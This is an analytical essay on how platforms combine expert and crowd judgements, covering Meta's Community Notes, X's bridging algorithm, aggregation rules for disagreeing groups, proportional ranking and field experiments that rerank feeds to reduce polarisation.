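Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company was ending its fact-checking programme because there were "too many mistakes and too much censorship" (Hammer, 2025, *Meta ends fact-checking program on Facebook and Instagram*). According to Entrepreneur, Meta also considered the programme too biased. Corrections may have little effect on readers who distrust their source, and in a survey cited by Allen and colleagues, half of Americans, and 70% of Republicans, thought fact-checkers were biased.

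The charge that fact-checkers were biased is hard to test. OPB's *Meta says it will end fact checking* (2025) cites research showing that Republicans circulated more unfounded claims. A fair fact-checker would therefore have penalised Republicans more often, so unequal penalties would not prove bias. But fact-checkers also chose which claims to check, and they could have judged every claim fairly while checking one side more. OPB adds that researchers lack the data to settle the question for a whole platform.

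Meta also argues that the programme works at a larger scale. Mündges (2026) reports in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* that by September 2026 the US programme had over 1.4 million contributors and 50,000 notes, and that more than 200 million people saw a note in July. Meta says it now labels twice as many posts a day as the fact-checkers did. Mündges points out that there is only one note for every 28 contributors, and suspects that people will lose interest if their notes are never published.

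A programme that produces more notes may still miss the claims that matter most. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, looked at posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. Only 3.0% of those on Instagram carried a note, compared with 20.5% on X. The posts without one included false claims about children's vaccines and election fraud. This comparison relies on the fact-checkers' judgement of what is important, which is part of what Meta disputes, though almost anyone could reasonably consider a vaccine rumour a priority. Meta also replies that its programme is newer than X's.

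The Oversight Board, a body of outside experts that Meta set up to review its decisions, has advised against treating community notes as a substitute for fact-checking. In *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (March 2026), the Board accepted that notes could add context and support free expression, but doubted that they could deal with harmful misinformation, because few are published and many arrive late. It also warned that a system built around one main political divide could publish misleading notes about a minority if the majority groups on both sides agree with the notes. The European fact-checking network EFCSN (2026) welcomed the opinion. It had earlier suggested a "fast lane" in which fact-checkers' notes would appear automatically or their ratings would count for more.

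In September Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries. The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026) reports that the notes could replace professional fact-checking there. The Oversight Board (2026) responded that some of these countries have the risks it had warned about, such as large disinformation networks, and that it was still waiting for Meta's criteria for expansion. It added that notes often rely on fact-checkers' work, so cutting fact-checkers could weaken the notes. The Latin American digital-rights group Derechos Digitales warns in *Las notas comunitarias de Meta y los riesgos para los derechos humanos* that the pilot could increase violence and manipulation where groups hostile to human rights already exploit social media.

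The good results for crowds support Meta's policy less than they seem to. Allen and colleagues invited people to rate randomly chosen articles, partly because organised groups find it hard to infiltrate an invited panel, whereas notes depend on volunteers who choose which posts to address. A platform could combine crowds and experts by having invited, politically balanced panels rate a large number of posts, then sending those that split the panel or could do serious harm to several fact-checkers. This would cost more than notes alone, but it would focus fact-checkers' time on the posts where a crowd is least reliable.

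### Facts and values in posts about self-harm

Experts can settle the facts and the public can settle the values when a post gives the wrong date for an election. This division is much harder to apply to a woman's post about how she stopped cutting herself, with her healed scars visible, because it may lead one reader to seek help and renew another's urge to self-harm.

Social media feeds mix helpful and harmful material on mental health. For *Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (2026), Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi ran 30 new TikTok accounts for a week. Some accounts began by searching for "depression help" and others for phrases such as "I feel depressed and lonely". When accounts kept watching mental-health videos, those videos grew to about 45% of the feed. Accounts that searched for help got more supportive videos, but they still got harmful ones, including some about suicide and self-harm.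 Accounts that skipped mental-health videos still saw some, but far fewer.

The labels behind these results mix facts with values. The most common kinds of "potentially harmful" video were self-diagnosis and "toxic positivity", which means insisting on cheerfulness whatever the circumstances. A clinician can estimate how often people diagnose themselves wrongly, but deciding whether a platform should discourage self-diagnosis also takes a value judgement, since it may be the first step towards help for someone who can't get an appointment. The labelling model was only moderately accurate, scoring about 0.64 out of 1 for both helpful and harmful videos when checked against one person's labels. A feed that relied on it would rank many supportive videos too low.

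Suppose clinicians estimate a 20% chance that the woman's post does more harm than good. That estimate doesn't say whether to hide it. If $H$ is the loss from showing a harmful post and $B$ is the loss from hiding a helpful one, hiding is the better choice when the probability of harm exceeds

$$\frac{B}{B+H}$$

If showing a harmful post is as bad as removing a harmless one, the cut-off for removal is a 50% chance of harm. If showing a harmful post is nine times as bad, the cut-off is 10%. Two clinicians who give a post the same chance of harm, somewhere between 10% and 50%, could therefore disagree about removing it because they weigh the two mistakes differently. A platform that asks them only "Is this harmful?" can't separate their estimate of harm from how they weigh the mistakes.

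The platform should ask experts for probabilities, how sure they are of them, and which readers are at risk, and decide the cut-off separately. This keeps the useful part of the proposed division. But the general public may not be the right group to choose the cut-off, since most people would not lose support if the post were removed or be in danger if it stayed up. People who have self-harmed have more at stake, as do teenagers who have not but may come across the post. The two questions also cannot be answered entirely separately, because people need to know how large the risk is before they can say what they would accept, and clinicians need to hear what readers gain from such posts before they can count the benefits.

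### When experts and a community disagree

Suppose clinicians want to hide all pictures of healed scars, and people with such scars object. The two groups may disagree about several things at once, and each disagreement needs a different remedy.

Clinicians and community members may disagree about what a post means. Community members are usually the better guides to this because they know whether a phrase is a joke, a confession or a coded tip. The two groups may also disagree about how a post affects readers. Their experience is evidence, but neither a clinician's patients nor the people who recovered and stayed to talk about it are a representative sample of everyone who saw such posts. Before applying a rule everywhere, a platform could ask consenting adults how they felt after seeing such posts, with clinicians involved and help available. If the two groups agree about the effects but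 still disagree about the rule, they disagree about how much risk to accept, and more clinical knowledge will not resolve that.

Adults have a strong claim to accept a risk in their own feeds, but a weaker claim to accept it for strangers or children. Instagram's 2019 policy makes roughly this distinction. It lets an account's followers see the scars but does not recommend them to other people. But this means that someone who has just begun to look for others with the same experience may not find them.

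Deferring entirely to the community can be dangerous. *Safer for Whom?* points out that people with an eating disorder may regard its symptoms as progress towards a personal goal, so a pro-anorexia forum might vote to keep the posts that are making its members ill. People in recovery are also part of the affected community, and they may vote differently. Deferring entirely to clinicians is also risky. Eating disorders are stereotyped as affecting thin, White women, and the safety of the chatbots' answers in *Safer for Whom?* varied by race, gender and, above all, body size. Experts who mostly see patients fitting the stereotype could write rules that overlook everyone else.

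A platform has to decide how to handle posts while people still disagree about them. If one side fears that a post could lead to a death and the other fears a loss of reach, the platform can reasonably limit recommendations first, since it can reverse that later. It should also publish the reason and set a date to reconsider, because a temporary restriction that nobody reviews becomes permanent. On Reddit, moderators who reverse a colleague's decision have on average 51 days more experience than that colleague. Seniority may be a sensible way to settle a dispute about formatting, but for a post about suicide it would be better to ask a clinician and someone who has been suicidal.

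## Combining the judgements of groups that disagree

Suppose a platform can recommend only one of three posts to everybody, and it has asked three groups of users whether they approve of each post, or predicted their answers. Group A makes up 60% of users, group B 30% and group C 10%. The table gives the share of each group that approves of each post, followed by the post's score under three aggregation rules.

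| Post | A (60%) | B (30%) | C (10%) | Average over users | Least satisfied group | Average over groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 | **0.73** | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| Q | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | **0.60** | 0.60 |
| R | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.40 | **0.62** |

Each rule has a different winner, although nobody's opinion of any post has changed.

Averaging over users assumes that people count equally, so a gain for many can outweigh a loss for a few. Ranking by the least satisfied group, known as *maximin*, assumes that no group should have to accept a post it rejects just because others like it. How much the others like it makes no difference, so Q would still rank above P even if everyone in A and B approved of P.

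Averaging over groups gives each group equal weight, much as each country has one vote in the UN General Assembly. One member of C then counts as much as six members of A. Equal weighting is easier to defend for nations or faiths than for clusters that an analyst found in click data.

All three rules also ignore how strongly people feel. The table would look the same whether the 90% of C who reject P find it dull or threatening.

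### Exaggerated votes and invented groups

Redrawing the groups doesn't change an average over users, so cheating requires adding accounts. Supporters of R would need 216 fake accounts for every 1,000 real users for R to overtake P.

Maximin is much easier to manipulate. Members of C prefer R to Q, so some of them could pretend to dislike Q, and R would win if this lowered C's reported approval of Q from 0.6 to 0.3. A few accounts could also make R win by getting the platform to recognise them as a fourth group that dislikes everything except R, because the rule doesn't depend on group size.

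Averaging over groups lets a group gain influence by splitting. If A registers as two groups with identical opinions, P's score rises to 0.625 and R's falls to 0.59, so P wins.

Compromise rules have the same weakness. *Prosocial Media* (Weyl, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes two. Polis, an online consultation tool used in Taiwan, multiplies the groups' approval rates, which makes Q the winner here. If C splits in two, its approval rates are multiplied in twice and R wins. Other systems weight each group by the square root of its size, on the grounds that members of a group tend to make the same mistakes, so each extra member adds less information. P wins under that rule, but if C registers as four equal groups, its total weight doubles and R wins.

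Under all these rules except the average over users, whoever defines the groups strongly influences the result. A platform can fix a list of groups in advance, which leaves out anyone whose group isn't on it, or it can infer the groups from people's behaviour.

### Bridging and the Community Notes model

*Bridging* means favouring content that people approve of across groups that usually disagree. Maximin and the product rule used by Polis are simple bridging rules, but they need a list of groups. Community Notes on X does not need one, because its model infers from past ratings who usually disagrees with whom.

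As on Meta's platforms, users write the notes and rate one another's, here as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The model predicts the rating that rater $u$ gives to note $n$:

$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is a general mean for all ratings, and the rater's intercept, $i_u$, measures how lenient the rater is. The note's intercept, $i_n$, measures how helpful people find the note whatever their viewpoint. The factors $f_u$ and $f_n$ place the rater and the note on a single line of viewpoints with zero in the middle. If both factors are on the same side of zero, their product is positive, which raises the predicted rating. X's software fits these numbers to the actual ratings, with a penalty on large values.

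For example, suppose that $\mu$ is 0.2, all raters are equally lenient ($i_u=0$), and every rater sits at either +1 or −1. Eighty raters on one side and twenty on the other rate two notes. Leaving out the penalty, the model gives:

| Note | Rating from the 80 | Rating from the 20 | Plain average | Note's intercept | Note's factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
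| Bridging | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.5 | 0 |

The partisan note has the higher plain average, but the model attributes much of its support to shared viewpoint. X's basic rule shows a note if its intercept is at least 0.4, so readers would see only the bridging note.

The penalty used in fitting the model makes the rule stricter. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted the model to X's public data with a penalty five times as heavy on intercepts as on viewpoint factors. Fitted this way, the model attributes support to shared viewpoint where it can, and only the rest to the note's helpfulness. The penalty also pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero, so even a very good note can't score highly until enough people have rated it.

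### The current rule and notes written by AI

*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) and *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) both give the intercept cut-off as 0.4. A note's viewpoint factor must also lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and an intercept below −0.05 marks the note as not helpful. According to Andreou and Sirivianos, X now also runs separate models for particular topics and groups of raters, requires a minimum surplus of helpful ratings, and filters out raters it considers unreliable. An intercept of 0.4 in the basic model therefore does not by itself determine whether a note appears.

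Truong and colleagues cite figures showing that only 8.3% of the notes submitted up to January 2025 reached helpful status, and that these took 26 hours on average. In November 2025, X announced a pilot of a new way to combine ratings. A public comment to the Oversight Board (2025) links the pilot to complaints about slowness.

The larger change is that AI can now write notes. Since late 2025, AI accounts have been able to propose notes, which people rate in the same way as everyone else's. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* counted 27 such accounts. In February 2026, X added Collaborative Notes. When a contributor requests a note on a post, an AI model drafts one, and contributors then rate it and suggest changes (Engadget, *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft*).

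*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) reports that AI writers supported 86% growth in the helpful notes shown widely on X. Most of the AI notes that raters found helpful were on posts for which no human had proposed a note.

In a separate field test, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), 13.1% of an AI writer's notes reached helpful status, compared with 18.0% of human notes. But raters judged 1.1% of the AI notes unhelpful, compared with 4.1% of the human notes. The AI notes were submitted later and collected fewer ratings, which lowers their scores in the model. The gap in helpful notes may therefore not reflect their quality.

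More notes could help a small group whose members have no time to write them. But the AI system that writes notes learns from the community's past ratings, and other models steer raters towards the notes most likely to succeed. If raters have rarely approved notes about a group's concerns, the system will probably learn to propose fewer such notes.

### What a single line of viewpoints leaves out

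In the example, twenty raters were enough to block a note that eighty liked. Bridging therefore strongly protects a minority at one end of the line, but not one whose members are spread along it.

Suppose an ethnic minority makes up 10% of the raters on each political side, and someone writes a note explaining that a phrase in a popular post is a coded insult. Every minority rater marks the note helpful. The others don't see why it matters, and their ratings average 0.5. Both sides then average 0.55, and with the same general mean of 0.2, the note's intercept is 0.35, which is too low for X to show it. A note that everyone finds moderately useful would get the same intercept.

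Suppose someone writes a misleading note about the minority. Outsiders on both sides give it 0.7 on average, and every minority rater marks it unhelpful. The average across all raters is 0.63 and the intercept is 0.43, so the note appears. The Oversight Board raised this danger about Meta's programme. Even when everybody rates honestly, a true note that matters to one group can fail and a false note about that group can pass.

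Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether one line of viewpoints is enough by hiding some ratings and predicting them. On data released in July 2026, adding one line to the intercepts reduced the typical prediction error from 0.377 to 0.309. A second line reduced it to 0.290, and a third only to 0.289. They interpret the first line as left versus right, and the second as trust in institutions, because notes about COVID and Ukraine are furthest out on it. They did not measure raters' trust directly, and part of the second line may reflect region or language.

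Whether readers see a note is closely related to how much it divides people on the second line. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided left from right, Andreou and Sirivianos found that X had published 71.5% of those that divided people least on the second line, but only 11.7% of those that divided people most. These divisive notes also had low intercepts in the two-line model, so X would not publish them if it added a line without changing the rule. X would have to decide whether a note needs support across both divides, which is stricter than the present rule, or across either one, which is looser.

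Even a model with two lines could miss a small group. Suppose a group casts 1% of all ratings, and adding a line for its particular concerns would halve the squared error on those ratings. The typical error overall would fall by about 0.0007, roughly as much as it did with the third line. A designer who adds lines only when average accuracy clearly improves would probably leave out the small group's line.

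Notes on contested subjects are generally less likely to be published. In the data that Andreou and Sirivianos used, X published 27.2% of notes about scams, but 6.7% of those about immigration and 6.3% of those about Israel and Gaza. *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2026) examines 1.9 million notes alongside data on political attitudes in 13 countries, and also concludes that the design leaves divisive content under-moderated.

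Defenders of bridging can reply that this caution is deliberate. A note appears under somebody else's post with the platform's backing, whereas if raters reject a good note, the post stays as it was. Some of the unpublished notes on divisive subjects are also probably poor. X gave the model one line to avoid *overfitting* (learning accidental patterns in sparse data), according to its documentation, and expects to add more as the data grow. These are good reasons not to publish every note that one group wants. But caution about partisan notes does not stop the misleading note about the minority, because both parties like it.

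X also deserves credit for its openness, because outsiders could find these problems only by running its published code on its published ratings. Truong and colleagues point out that Meta and TikTok use the same core algorithm but release neither their code nor their ratings. Meta states on its *Community Notes* page that the community, not Meta, decides what people write and rate, but Meta still chooses the rule that combines the ratings. X's data release has also shrunk, from 212.9 million usable ratings in June 2026 to 55.7 million in July.

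### Too few raters, and pressure to agree

A more basic problem for small language communities is that their notes get too few ratings. Andreou and Sirivianos found only 1,921 notes in Greek script among 2.33 million. X published 7.8% of them, compared with 10.9% of all notes. But Greek notes typically had 19 ratings, while the median across the platform was 37. Once Andreou and Sirivianos adjusted for the number of ratings, the Greek rate was 11.7%, and only Hindi, of the ten language communities they examined, remained below the overall rate. Recruiting more raters would therefore help more than lowering the cut-off. A lower cut-off would also make it easier for an organised group to take over a small community's notes.

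X's system for scoring raters may also discourage dissent. In September 2022 X, then called Twitter, began to score raters by how often they agreed with the final verdict on a note, and new contributors need a high enough score before they can write notes. Alimohammadi and colleagues found that the share of raters on the minority side of the viewpoint scale then fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and that those who remained moved closer to the middle. Long-standing raters shifted more than newcomers, so new recruits do not fully explain the change. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, so the scoring may not be the only cause.

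Alimohammadi and colleagues propose weighting raters by how consistent their ratings are after accounting for the note and the rater's usual viewpoint, so someone who steadily disagrees with the majority would keep their influence. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, would instead give more weight to raters whose ratings track a note's quality beyond what their viewpoint explains. They argue that this need not punish an expert who spots a flaw that others miss, because later ratings will confirm the expert's judgement. They acknowledge that this assumes the truth eventually spreads. If outsiders never learn what the coded insult means, the minority's ratings will keep looking like errors.

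Organised raters can also block notes. Truong and colleagues simulated 10,750 raters and 20,000 notes. Once about 12% of the raters consistently marked down helpful notes, no helpful note got through. The filter for unreliable raters stopped working because those raters had shifted the consensus it relied on. People also try this in practice. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes Tow Center speaks to contributors* describes a Telegram channel that urged its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a particular note as unhelpful. The note lost its helpful status after about a day.

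The campaign may not have caused this, because notes also disappear without one. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that notes tend to disappear as people with dissimilar views rate them. Bridging is supposed to work this way, so it is hard to tell whether a note disappeared because of honest disagreement or sabotage.

### Labelling posts by the communities they unite or divide

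Weyl and colleagues propose ranking posts by their role within many overlapping communities, so that the ranking doesn't depend on a single divide. A community might be a nation, a faith, a profession or a cluster of people with similar attitudes. Within each community, a post can be *bridging*, if members who usually disagree accept it, or *balancing*, if it represents one side of a dispute and the feed shows the other sides too.

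Each post would carry a label showing whether a group agrees on it or is divided over it. An American might see "Americans agree on" above one post and "Americans are debating" above another, with a link to the main arguments on each side. Republicans could agree on a post that divides the country as a whole, and the labels would show both. Weyl and colleagues hope to correct the common mistake of assuming that a post popular in one's own circle is popular everywhere.

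The share of user $p$'s attention that post $m$ gets would be proportional to

$$\lambda_p\,\psi(m,p)+\sum_{c} d(c,p)\,\lambda_c\,\psi(m,c)$$

where the sum covers the communities $c$ that the user belongs to. The score $\psi(m,c)$ is the community's interest in the post multiplied by its bridging or balancing strength, whichever is greater. The user's devotion to the community is $d(c,p)$, and $\lambda_c$ is the community's weight in the algorithm. The first term does the same for the user as an individual, whose loyalties may also pull in different directions.

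Suppose a post about a temple scores 0.8 in a small religious community and 0.02 in the nation, while a post about a national holiday scores 0.1 in the community and 0.4 in the nation. If we ignore the individual term and give the communities equal weight, a user equally devoted to both will see the temple post ranked first, by 0.41 to 0.25. This improves on a single national measure, under which the temple post would hardly appear. But a user who belongs only to the nation will still almost never see it, so the proposal does more to help members of a minority reach each other than to help them reach outsiders.

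Balancing is meant to show a community's internal disputes to all its members. However, Weyl and colleagues define it over a community's principal subgroups and expect there to be two to seven of these, so a group with 2% of the population may be left out. The label "Americans are debating" could also mislead readers about facts, since it would be accurate even above a false claim about vaccines.

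Communities would raise their weights by paying the platform or accepting advertisements. If the nation tripled its weight in the example, the holiday post would rank first, by 0.65 to 0.43. Weyl and colleagues accept that new and poorly organised communities could not pay at first. They expect platforms to support these communities as future customers, as the maker of an operating system supports software developers, but this gives a platform little reason to support a group that will always be poor.

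They also make groups harder to invent. A community becomes active only if people's behaviour shows that it exists and the platform accepts someone as its legitimate representative, and it has little influence unless enough members opt in. Members could vote to replace the representative. These checks would stop C from simply registering as four groups, but they leave the platform to judge who speaks for a community, which can be as contentious as any ranking. They also require a record of people's memberships, which could endanger a gay user in a hostile country. Weyl and colleagues suggest letting users hide their membership of one community from others. The design is a proposal, and they do not prove that it would have the effects they hope for.

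### Sharing out the places in a feed

Recommending one post to everybody forces a choice between P, Q and R, but groups can share the many places in a feed or comment section. Political scientists and computer scientists have studied the same problem in committee elections. In *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*, Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025) give a simple example in which sixty people approve of ten comments and forty others approve of ten different ones. If a site shows the ten comments with the most approval, it shows only those the larger group approves of. A proportional selection would include six of the larger group's choices and four of the smaller group's.

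Their method uses a weaker guarantee called *justified representation*. Suppose a site has $n$ users and shows $k$ comments. Any group of at least $n/k$ users who all approve of the same comment is large enough to deserve a place. A selection satisfies the guarantee if, in every such group, at least one person approves of at least one comment shown. Among the selections that satisfy the guarantee, the site picks the one with the highest total score, which can measure engagement, bridging or anything else.

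Finding the best such selection can take too long on a large site, so Revel and colleagues use a shortcut. They add comments that cover unrepresented users until the guarantee holds, then fill the remaining places with the highest-scoring comments.

They tested this on comments about American campus protests from two online sessions with about 300 people each. They selected eight comments for each of ten questions. The table shows how many people approved of none of the eight, and the "price" of the guarantee, which is the total score without the guarantee divided by the total score with it.

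| Comments ranked by | Nobody to represent them, before | After | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of approvals | 18% | 5% | 1.05 |
| Lowest approval among left, centre and right | 15% | 4% | 1.06 |
| Jigsaw's scores for qualities such as respect and reasoning | 4% | 2% | 1.18 |

Bridging between left, centre and right excluded almost as many people as counting approvals did. The guarantee fixed most of this and lowered the bridging score by about 6%. The loss could have been far larger, because the highest bridging score possible without the guarantee can be up to $k$ times the highest possible with it, and here $k$ is 8. The loss stays small when users fall into a few groups, each with at least one comment that all its members approve. With $g$ such groups, reserving one comment for each leaves $k-g$ places for the highest scorers, so the ratio between the two scores is at most $k/(k-g)$.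 For two groups and eight places, that is 1.33.

Each participant had voted on only a few comments, so these results rely partly on votes predicted by software. Revel and colleagues suspect that the predictions favoured longer comments, which may explain why Jigsaw's scores did so well. They also did not show the new rankings to anyone.

Justified representation has a big practical advantage over the rules that count groups, because it doesn't need a list of them. The groups come from what people approve of, so they can differ between a thread about a city budget and one about basketball, and the site never has to record anyone's race or religion. A group also gains nothing by splitting. But people can still cheat by hiding their approval of a comment that is sure to be chosen, which makes them look unrepresented and may get another comment they like chosen.

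The guarantee also covers only groups above a minimum size. With eight places, a group needs 12.5% of users, so C isn't guaranteed a place. C would need ten places, and a group with 2% of users would need fifty. Even a guaranteed place may be the last one in the selection, which many readers never reach. *Proportional Rankings* (Skowron, Lackner and colleagues, 2016) addresses this by requiring that each group get a fair share of the items a reader sees, whether the reader stops after five or fifty. If groups of 60%, 30% and 10% of users like entirely different posts, the first ten places would hold about six posts for the first group, three for the second and one for the third.

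Any large enough group gets a proportional share, including one united by hostility to a minority. A platform would therefore have to apply its rules on abuse before sharing out the places. Proportional shares cannot settle what those rules should be. A post is either removed or left up, so groups that disagree about removing it still need a rule for choosing one judgement over the others.

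## What happened when altered feeds were tested on real users

Researchers tested most of the rankings described so far either in a single session or on stored data. To learn whether a ranking changes people's attitudes or habits, they have to alter the feeds people actually use and then wait. Until recently only the platforms could do this, but outside researchers now use browser extensions that intercept a feed on its way from the platform to the screen.

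### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

The largest trial of this kind ran from September 2024 to February 2025, around the US presidential election. For *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) recruited people who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a computer, and analysed the 9,386 who kept the study's browser extension for at least a week. The extension randomly assigned each person to a control group or one of five altered rankings. When someone opened a feed, the extension sent the first posts (usually about 50) to the researchers' server, which returned a new list after half a second. The control group's posts also went to the server but were returned unchanged, so the delay was the same for everyone.

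Three of the five rankings won a competition judged by fifteen academics, fourteen at American universities and one at a Canadian university. According to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the judges looked for a plausible theory, an effect large enough to detect, and a change that "seems like a good idea". The research team chose the other two rankings, which use classifiers from Google's Jigsaw, and Jigsaw paid for part of the testing. The organisers did not plan to let users adjust the rankings. They liked the idea, but they also wanted to find good defaults, because most people won't use controls.

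- *Uprank Bridging* reorders posts and comments by the average of six Jigsaw scores: reasoning, personal stories, shared interests, compassion, respect and curiosity.
- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* starts from the same average and subtracts points for insults, threats, stereotyping, moral outrage and similar qualities.
- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaces the most political fifth of a feed, mainly with posts that GPT-4o judged politically surprising, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democrat.
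- *Diverse Approval* replaces posts on politics and social issues with ones that a language model expects both the average Republican and the average Democrat to find "valuable, interesting, and engaging".
- *Add News* inserts posts from 95 outlets that two rating organisations consider reliable. It matches them to topics the user already sees and limits them to 15% of the feed.

Diverse Approval used GPT-4o-mini, not actual Republicans and Democrats, to rate each party's approval of each post from 1 to 5. A post qualified if it scored at least 3 for both parties. This is demographic prompting with party as the trait, and the researchers did not systematically check the scores against real people's opinions. Community Notes, by contrast, uses ratings from people. A weak result for Diverse Approval is therefore little evidence about how ranking by real approval from both parties would perform.

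### A small drop in polarisation

The main attitude the trial tried to change was *affective polarisation*, or how much more warmly people feel towards supporters of their own party than towards those of the other. Participants rated each side on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), and said how comfortable they were having friends from each party. Across all five rankings, an index combining these answers fell by 0.027 standard deviations compared with the control group. The gap between the two thermometer ratings, which averaged about 40 degrees, shrank by about 1.5 degrees. This gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in the United States, so Stray and colleagues equate the effect to reversing two and a half years of growth.

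That comparison overstates how certain the result is. The drop in the index is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but the 1.5-degree change is not. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a drop of about 3 degrees to a very slight rise. The trial also had ten primary outcomes. If the rankings had no effect and the outcomes were independent, there would be a 40% chance that at least one of them would be significant at the 5% level. The best reason to believe the effect is that all five rankings changed the outcome in the same direction, but this is weaker evidence than five separate trials would provide because the rankings shared one control group.

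The researchers found no clear effect on well-being, knowledge of recent news, empathy for the other party, support for partisan violence or beliefs about the other side's support for it. Trust in people in general rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. Users reported slightly worse experiences (by 0.038 standard deviations) on questions such as whether they had recently learned something useful or seen content that was bad for the world.

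The table shows each ranking's results compared with the control group. Polarisation and experience are in standard deviations, time is in minutes per day, and bold marks results significant at the 5% level.

| Ranking | Polarisation | Experience | Facebook | Reddit | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | −0.19 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | **−0.042** | −0.016 | **−0.37** | **−0.22** | **+0.48** |
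| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | **−0.064** | **−0.46** | −0.14 | **+0.36** |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | +0.01 | **−0.51** |
| Add News | **−0.044** | **−0.068** | **−0.38** | −0.04 | +0.19 |

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* reports that the trial was too small to tell the rankings apart, so this table doesn't show which one worked best. The two significant drops in polarisation are also probably overestimates. A measured drop had to be about 0.033 or more to be statistically significant, so a ranking with a true effect of 0.03 could reach significance only if chance inflated its result.

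Add News did not increase news knowledge, which was its main goal, and participants reported worse experiences. The team suggests that news about the other party may be unpleasant to read. It also acknowledges that it never really tested the rankings with users before the trial, which might have caught some of these problems.

### Whether a better feed costs engagement

Platforms may reject a ranking that is good for society if people use the service less, as Facebook did with its demotion of posts that users rated "bad for the world". Across the five rankings, Stray and colleagues report that time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. They conclude that social benefits need not conflict with a business built on engagement. The increase on X supports this, because no change could have increased time spent if X's ranking were already the best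 possible one for keeping people on the site.

Participants averaged under six minutes a day on Facebook on their computers, so a loss of 0.37 minutes is about 7% of their time there. A company that depends on advertising would not consider that small. On X, time spent increased by about 11% of a daily average of three minutes. The team says it doesn't know why the platforms differed.

The pooled figures for time may also describe only two of the five rankings. They are almost identical to the combined figures for the two Jigsaw rankings, whereas a plain average of the five results for X gives an increase of only 0.13 minutes. This may be because the statistical model compares people who enrolled at the same time and are equally far into their treatment. For the pooled analysis, the researchers counted the control group's time in treatment from September, when the Jigsaw rankings began, so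 the three rankings that began in October may have had no matching controls. The table avoids this problem because the researchers compared each ranking separately with controls given the same starting date. In those comparisons, Diverse Approval cut time on X by half a minute, or about a sixth. The effect on engagement therefore seems to depend on the ranking and platform.

### A ten-day experiment on X

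An earlier experiment targeted hostile posts more directly. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) studied 1,256 Democrats and Republicans on X in the summer of 2024. A language model checked political posts for the eight anti-democratic attitudes that Jia and colleagues had turned into prompts, and a post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four of them. After three days with the normal feed, one group spent a week with these posts pushed far down the feed. Another group got extra hostile posts, taken from the feeds of participants who shared their politics. Each of these groups had its own control group.

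A 2024 preprint of the same work, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, reports that people who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their controls, while those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Seeing fewer hostile posts also reduced anger and sadness while people were reading, and seeing more increased them, but neither effect appeared in the survey after the experiment. About three-quarters of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, so few of them can have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

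Piccardi and colleagues' 2.1 degrees is a change in warmth towards the other party, while the Challenge's 1.5 degrees is a change in the gap between warmth towards each party. Roughly half of the Challenge's change came from people feeling cooler towards their own side, so on Piccardi and colleagues' measure its effect was probably under one degree. A weaker effect is unsurprising, because the Challenge's participants spent about nine minutes a day on the three platforms combined. Piccardi and colleagues' participants spent 44 minutes a day on X alone, and demotion removed 91% of the hostile posts they would otherwise have seen.

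Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on engagement and expect any effect to be small. But people whose feeds ranked hostile posts lower spent 42.2 minutes a day on X, compared with 46.8 in their control group. The experiment was too small to tell whether this 10% difference was due to chance, so it can't rule out a loss of use that a platform would care about.

### Why Meta's experiments found no effect

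Academics working with Meta ran several large experiments during the 2020 US election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023) moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, 2023) showed people less content from sources that shared their politics. A third experiment removed reshared posts. None of these changes had a detectable effect on polarisation, but the chronological feed substantially reduced the time people spent on both platforms.

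The most convincing explanation is that these experiments did not directly target hostility. A chronological feed doesn't rank hostile posts lower. On Facebook, it showed people less uncivil content but more political and untrustworthy content, and the effects of these changes may have cancelled out. Showing people more posts from the other side doesn't help much if those posts are insults. Piccardi and colleagues changed how much hostility people saw, and attitudes moved one way when it increased and the other way when it decreased.

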